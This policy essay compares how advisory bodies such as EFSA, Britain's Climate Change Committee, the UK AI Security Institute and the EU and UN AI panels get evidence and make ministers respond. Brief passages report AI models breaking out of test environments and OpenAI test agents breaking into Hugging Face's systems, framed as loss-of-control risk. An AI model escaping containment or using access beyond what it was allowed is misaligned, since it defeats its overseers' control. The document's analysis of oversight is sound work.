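A government that wants to protect its advisers has to put the protections in writing, usually in the law or agreement that sets up the advisory body. The bodies that advise on AI differ in six features that affect whether their findings reach decision-makers undistorted.

| Feature | What it guards against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law that sets up the body and lists its powers | A minister closing the body or narrowing its remit after bad news | Parliament needs time to pass the law and to update it, and its definitions age |
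| Somebody other than the principal appoints the members | A loaded choice of advisers, and anticipatory softening by members who want another term | Voters cannot easily change the advice, and the other appointer has interests too |
| A right to publish | Withholding, and ministers misquoting advice that nobody else can read | Advisers may write more timidly, and companies may share less |
| A duty on the government to reply | Silent overrides | Officials' time, and replies that say little |
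| Power to demand access to AI models | Companies withholding a model, and testers softening a finding to stay welcome | Companies may release models later in that country, or not at all |
| Speed | Principals deciding before the advice arrives | Less outside review, so more mistakes |

None of the AI bodies has all six. Two older European bodies have several, and have existed long enough to have a track record.

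### The European Food Safety Authority

After BSE and a 1999 scandal over dioxins in Belgian animal feed, the EU moved food risk assessment out of the European Commission. A 2002 regulation created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks in food, feed and pesticides. The Commission and the member states decide what to do about those risks, and may weigh other legitimate factors besides the science. This separation goes further than the Red Book, which advised against putting assessors and regulators in separate organisations.

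Panels of outside scientists write EFSA's opinions. EFSA's management board chooses the scientists after an open call, so no minister picks them directly, although governments nominate most of the board. EFSA must publish its opinions and may start an assessment without a request. If it disagrees with another official scientific body, the two must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint paper explaining it.

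These rules had a visible effect in April 2023, when EFSA reassessed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, and cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000. The cut made its own 2015 figure look far too lax. The European Medicines Agency disagreed with the method, and the two agencies published a paper on their differences. In December 2024, the Commission banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

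The separation works less well if the principal avoids deciding. A company applied in 2001 to grow a genetically modified maize called 1507 in the EU, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The Commission then put a proposal to ministers, who could not agree, and it did not pursue the matter further. EFSA's advice was public, but a duty to explain departures from it would not have helped, because nobody formally departed from it. Such a duty also needs a deadline for the decision.

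### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. A group of 96 scientists led by Christopher Portier, who had advised IARC's review, wrote to the European Commission to object.

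IARC and EFSA disagreed about whether glyphosate can cause cancer partly because they used different evidence. IARC read only publicly available studies and included commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and gave weight to unpublished studies by the manufacturers. They also disagreed about whether tumours in some of the same rats and mice were due to chance. Officials often explained the disagreement by saying that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while EFSA asks whether it does so at the doses people are exposed to. That explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA also assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

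Later research has not settled the dispute. An American study of more than 50,000 people who apply pesticides found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that worried IARC most. But a 2019 analysis that pooled several studies found about a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. EFSA's conclusion is defensible, and most other regulators agree with it.

But EFSA refused to release the manufacturers' studies in full, so the public could not fully check how it had reached its conclusion. An EU court annulled the refusals in 2019. Germany's risk assessment institute had written the first draft, and a study for members of the European Parliament found that about half of the draft's text on published health research came from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that it had checked the passages before adopting them. EFSA's rules protected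 it from ministers, but it still depended on the companies for its evidence, and AI testers depend on AI companies in much the same way.

The member states renewed the approval in 2017 for five years instead of the usual maximum of 15, a political compromise that did not change the assessment. Since March 2021, under new EU rules, EFSA has published the studies that companies submit, apart from confidential details. Companies must also register a study when they commission it, so that outsiders can notice if the result never appears. A similar rule for AI would require developers to register a safety test before running it.

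EFSA's process was open but slow. The manufacturers applied for the next renewal in December 2019, and EFSA published its conclusion in July 2023. It found no critical concerns but listed several gaps in the data, and the Commission renewed the approval until 2033. If an AI assessment took three and a half years, the developer would have replaced the model several times before it was finished.

### The Climate Change Committee

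The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 makes the government cap the country's emissions for five-year periods, called carbon budgets, about 12 years in advance. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, which recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress every year. The government must answer the progress report by 15 October, in addition to its duty to give reasons for choosing a different budget. (John Gummer, the minister with the beefburger, chaired the committee from 2012 to 2023 as Lord Deben.)

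Labour, coalition and Conservative governments set six carbon budgets between 2009 and 2021, each at the level the committee recommended. The fourth came closest to being rejected, in 2011, when the business secretary, Vince Cable, and the Treasury resisted it. The cabinet accepted it on condition of a review in 2014, which left it unchanged. In 2019 the government also adopted the committee's target of net zero emissions by 2050, within two months of the advice.

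The government's acceptance of all six budgets is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it seems, because a budget for 12 years' time demands little of the ministers who agree to it. The committee has had less success with measures that people would notice soon. Its July 2024 progress report found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, which the committee said would make the targets harder to reach. The committee may also recommend only budgets that it expects the government to accept, though the fight in 2011 suggests that it does not always do so.

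Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found that British parliamentarians from different parties treated the committee as a trusted source and often cited it to press for stronger policies. In other interviews by the same researchers, interviewees credited the Act with giving climate policy a long-term direction. These studies show that politicians used the advice, but not that they would have decided differently without it. Emissions fell partly because of the recession after 2008 and the decline of coal, and it is hard to say how much the committee contributed.

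The Act also gave outsiders legal duties they could enforce in court. In 2022 Friends of the Earth and two other groups challenged the government's net zero strategy in the High Court. The case revealed that officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver only 95% of the cuts required for the sixth carbon budget. Without the Act, this shortfall would probably not have become public. Parliament had not been told about it, and the minister had not received enough detail about what each policy would achieve. The judge ruled the strategy unlawful.

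Still, the committee depends on politicians. Ministers appoint its members, and after Gummer left in June 2023 it had only an interim chair for about two years. Parliament can also repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so.

### Testing by invitation in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, so the government department it belongs to could change its remit or close it without asking Parliament. It also relies on developers to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the science committee were concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get this access. Access has since improved, and the institute has tested some of the most capable models.

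The government elected in 2024 promised to establish the institute in law. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Such a law would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but would not help it if a company refused to hand over a model.

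On 19 October 2026 the government sought firmer powers by another route, proposing an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow after consulting industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. An AI developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or a data centre used its model. This would be a large change for cyber risks, but it seems poorly suited to a model that helps people make biological weapons if no such company uses that model.

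Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine them. She also fears that companies will keep their newest models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

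Those figures are weaker evidence against a British AI law than they seem. Britain had no law like the EU's AI Act, yet companies still held back 7% of releases there. Even if the Act explains the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected about 4% of releases, and European privacy and competition rules probably explain some of that. The figures do not show whether the affected models were important or how long the delays lasted.

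Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. This is a stronger argument against licensing than against mandatory access, because a company that already gives the institute access to its models would lose little if the law required it to continue.

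### Ten gaps that MPs found

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties and chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety. The report praises the institute but observes that it is "not a regulator". The MPs write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

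The MPs list ten gaps and make recommendations on each. Britain lacks:

- definitions of acceptable harm, with thresholds of risk;
- legal powers to get access to models;
- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release;
- a requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- a power to restrict or stop the use of a model;
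- safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it;
- adequate liability and compensation;
- adequate protection for whistleblowers.

The committee separates risk assessment from risk management. It wants researchers to inform decisions about which risks society should accept, and the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to make them. Fixing thresholds in advance would support this separation, because ministers would make the value judgement before they knew which company it would hurt. The drawback is that testers would face the most pressure when a result fell close to a threshold.

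The testing institute should probably not have the power to stop a release. If its findings automatically blocked products worth billions, every finding would invite a lawsuit, and the testers would have a new reason to soften what they report. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has no such power, so it can report a danger without having to defend a ban.

None of the ten headings deals with what happens to the institute's advice after it reaches ministers. A government could adopt every recommendation on access and still do nothing with the results. The government has two months to respond to a report like the MPs', according to the title page of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but no rule entitles the institute to a response.

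In the hearing on 30 November, Burnham proposed independent verification as one of the four guardrails, possibly by experts working inside the AI companies. According to the transcript, Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. An evaluator inside a company sees more, but if the company controls what the evaluator publishes, it can withhold findings just as a ministry can.

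### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that no British or American body has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models. The evaluation unit that would use this power had 36 staff when the power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Commission chose the 60 members of the scientific panel, who took office in June 2026. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel's main instrument is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The panel can send an alert without being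 asked, which guards against a commissioner who doesn't seek its advice.

An alert allows the Commission to act but doesn't oblige it to. The Commission may demand documents, test the model, or require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Act does not require the Commission to explain publicly why it did nothing. Panel members must also keep what they learn from companies confidential, so outsiders may have trouble finding out what an alert was about. If the panel wants information from a developer, it has to ask the Commission to request it.

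According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel supplied questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken out of test environments. The AI Office asked about every such case, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In November the members were still setting their priorities, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, which is reasonable for a panel in its first six months, but it means nobody yet knows how the Commission would treat an unwelcome one.

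### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 people after an open call, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and are meant to assess published research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI.

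The UN scientific panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

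Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the definition of AI agreed on by the panel's 40 members describes what AI systems do but leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio thinks that policies based on the definition will overlook those people too. The omission would be reframing by consensus, since 40 experts from different countries can agree most easily on a definition that blames nobody. The effect may be smaller than Salvaggio fears, because the panel does conclude elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

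The panel moved faster with its second publication. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two months later, on 21 September, the panel published a brief on the incident, unedited so that world leaders could have it at their annual meeting in New York. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

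The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. But the press release also contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which has no such caveat and is easier to quote.

### Seven bodies side by side

The comparison includes the *International AI Safety Report* and the US testing centre, CAISSI.

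| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Can it publish? | Must governments reply? | Evidence it can get | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EFSA | EU regulation | Its own board | Yes, and it must | Only under some laws | Studies that companies must submit | Months to years |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Act of Parliament | UK and devolved ministers | Yes | Yes, every year | Government and public data | Yearly |
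| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | Its department | It does, but has no legal right to | No | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Weeks |
| EU scientific panel | EU AI Act | European Commission | Within confidentiality rules | Not in public | What the AI Office obtains, by compulsion if necessary | Alerts at any time; none known |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Yes | No | Mainly published research | Yearly; one brief in two months |
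| *International AI Safety Report* | Government commission | UK government chose the chair | Yes | No | Published research | Yearly, with updates |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Part of a government agency | The administration | Officials paused its public reports in June 2026 | No | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Weeks |

The bodies that get access to unreleased models have the least control over publication, while those that publish freely rely mostly on what others have published. This is because companies share secrets more readily with institutions that keep them, and governments more easily tolerate independent authors who have no secrets. The EU comes closest to combining access with independence, but it divides them between the AI Office, which can demand a model, and the panel of independent experts.

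### Where a finding about a pathogen could get lost

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Testers give 30 people without laboratory training access to it, and let another 30 use only a search engine. Everyone attempts a harmless exercise that stands in for making a dangerous virus. Eleven people with the model succeed and three without it do. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The testers conclude that the model probably helps untrained people make a pathogen, but note that real viruses may be harder to make than the stand-in.

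**An institute inside a ministry, like Britain's.** The testers might never reach the finding, because the company could decline to give them the model or give it to them only four days before release. If they finish, they can tell the company and the minister the same afternoon, which is this design's great strength. The company may add safeguards at once, and it often has good reason to. If it disagrees with the testers, no one in the government can use AI law to stop the release. The ministry could also ask the institute to keep its conclusion private while talks continue. If the talks outlasted the three weeks, the public would learn nothing, even though nobody had broken a rule.

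An expert panel with a right of alarm, like the EU's, does not run laboratory trials itself, so one of its members would have to hear of a danger from elsewhere, perhaps from the company's own safety documents. If the panel then agreed on a reasoned alert, the Commission could demand access to the model and restrict it, which Britain cannot do. But the AI Office's few dozen evaluators might have other urgent cases and overlook the finding, or officials could decide not to act without having to explain why. The company could also avoid the process by launching in America first, and Europeans without access to the model could still catch a virus made with its help.

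No country has a statutory assessor for AI, but a law could create one that combines parts of EFSA and the Climate Change Committee. Developers would have to give it a model 30 days before release. The assessor would publish its conclusion without the dangerous details, and the minister would have five working days to accept it or give reasons for rejecting it. The finding would be hard to hide, but a model could fall outside the law's definition, or the assessor could rely on the company's own trials, as EFSA relied on manufacturers' studies. The minister could also accept the finding, promise a plan and do nothing, though this would be at most an open override, which voters could judge.

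(The UN panel would not see an unreleased model. It might explain the case well some months afterwards.)

Fixing one weakness may help less than expected, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that under the British design the company has an 80% chance of handing over the model in time, the testers have a 70% chance of finishing before release, and their finding then has a 75% chance of reaching the minister and the public intact. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three happen is 42%, and making any one step certain would raise it to at most 60%.

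| Change to the design | Model handed over | Tests finished in time | Finding arrives intact | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| A right to publish | 80% | 70% | 95% | 53% |
| Power to demand the model | 100% | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| Power to delay release until the tests end | 80% | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| All of these | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The percentages are made up, but in any such chain, each reform alone leaves a large chance of losing the finding at another step. The calculation omits the reforms' drawbacks. The power to delay probably has the largest, because it would hold up harmless models too. A government could limit this by setting a maximum delay, after which the company may go ahead and the testers publish what they have.

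### Whether independence costs influence

Experienced advisers often object that an independent body can say what it likes because nobody has to listen, and that ministers trust people they see every day who understand their problems. Ministers could ignore David Nutt's independent drugs committee, for example, and Crawford and Sobel's model gives the advisers' view some support.

EFSA and the Climate Change Committee are not close to ministers, but the law gives them a role in some decisions. The Commission waits for EFSA's conclusion before it proposes to renew a pesticide's approval, and a British government cannot set a carbon budget without first getting the committee's advice. This legal role can make up for not having a minister's confidence, at least for the decisions it covers. It helps less with others, such as the date of the petrol car ban.

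Giving an advisory body legal weight also gives politicians more reason to control it. American law ties insurers' coverage of vaccines to the recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose members Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed in 2025. He would have had less reason to replace them if their votes had no legal effect. A government should therefore protect appointments to an AI assessor when it gives the assessor legal weight. Otherwise the next minister can get the desired finding by choosing new members, and that finding will have legal force.

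An advisory body can also be close to government and still have some independence. The directors of the UK AI Security Institute work inside the government, yet the public could read their November letter within a day because the prime minister was willing to allow it. A rule letting the directors publish such letters themselves after, say, 14 days would preserve their access to Downing Street without making publication depend on the prime minister's goodwill. However, ministers might then ask them for less advice in writing.

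### How thin the evidence is

Nobody has tested these designs against one another. The table covers only seven bodies, while six features that a body either has or lacks make 64 possible combinations. The bodies also differ in subject, country and age. If the Climate Change Committee has been more influential than SAGE, the cause could be its statute, the slower pace of climate policy, or something else.

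Governments also choose advisory bodies for reasons that affect how well those bodies work. British MPs passed the Climate Change Act, which created the Climate Change Committee, almost unanimously at a time when the main parties were competing to look green. That consensus probably also led governments to accept the committee's first carbon budgets. A committee with the same powers might achieve much less on a subject that divides the parties, and AI could become such a subject.

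Comparing advisory bodies by their known failures also makes open bodies look worse than closed ones, even if the open ones are better. Anyone can count the Climate Change Committee recommendations that ministers ignored, because both the advice and the replies are public, but warnings that a secretive body gave and a minister suppressed can't be counted.

The AI bodies have little record to study. The EU panel is six months old and the UN panel is ten months old, and neither has yet publicly clashed with a government over a specific model. Their early output shows that experts from many countries can agree on a text quickly, but not how a government would respond to a warning that was expensive to act on.

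Many European countries now have climate councils with different powers, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often governments answer them and what those governments do next. EFSA changed its rules in March 2021, so researchers could also compare its pesticide reviews before and after that date. Britain's Parliament may soon give the government power to inspect AI companies. If it does, researchers could check whether the institute receives models earlier than it did under voluntary access. They would need to know how many days before each release the institute received the model. The institute could start publishing those figures now.
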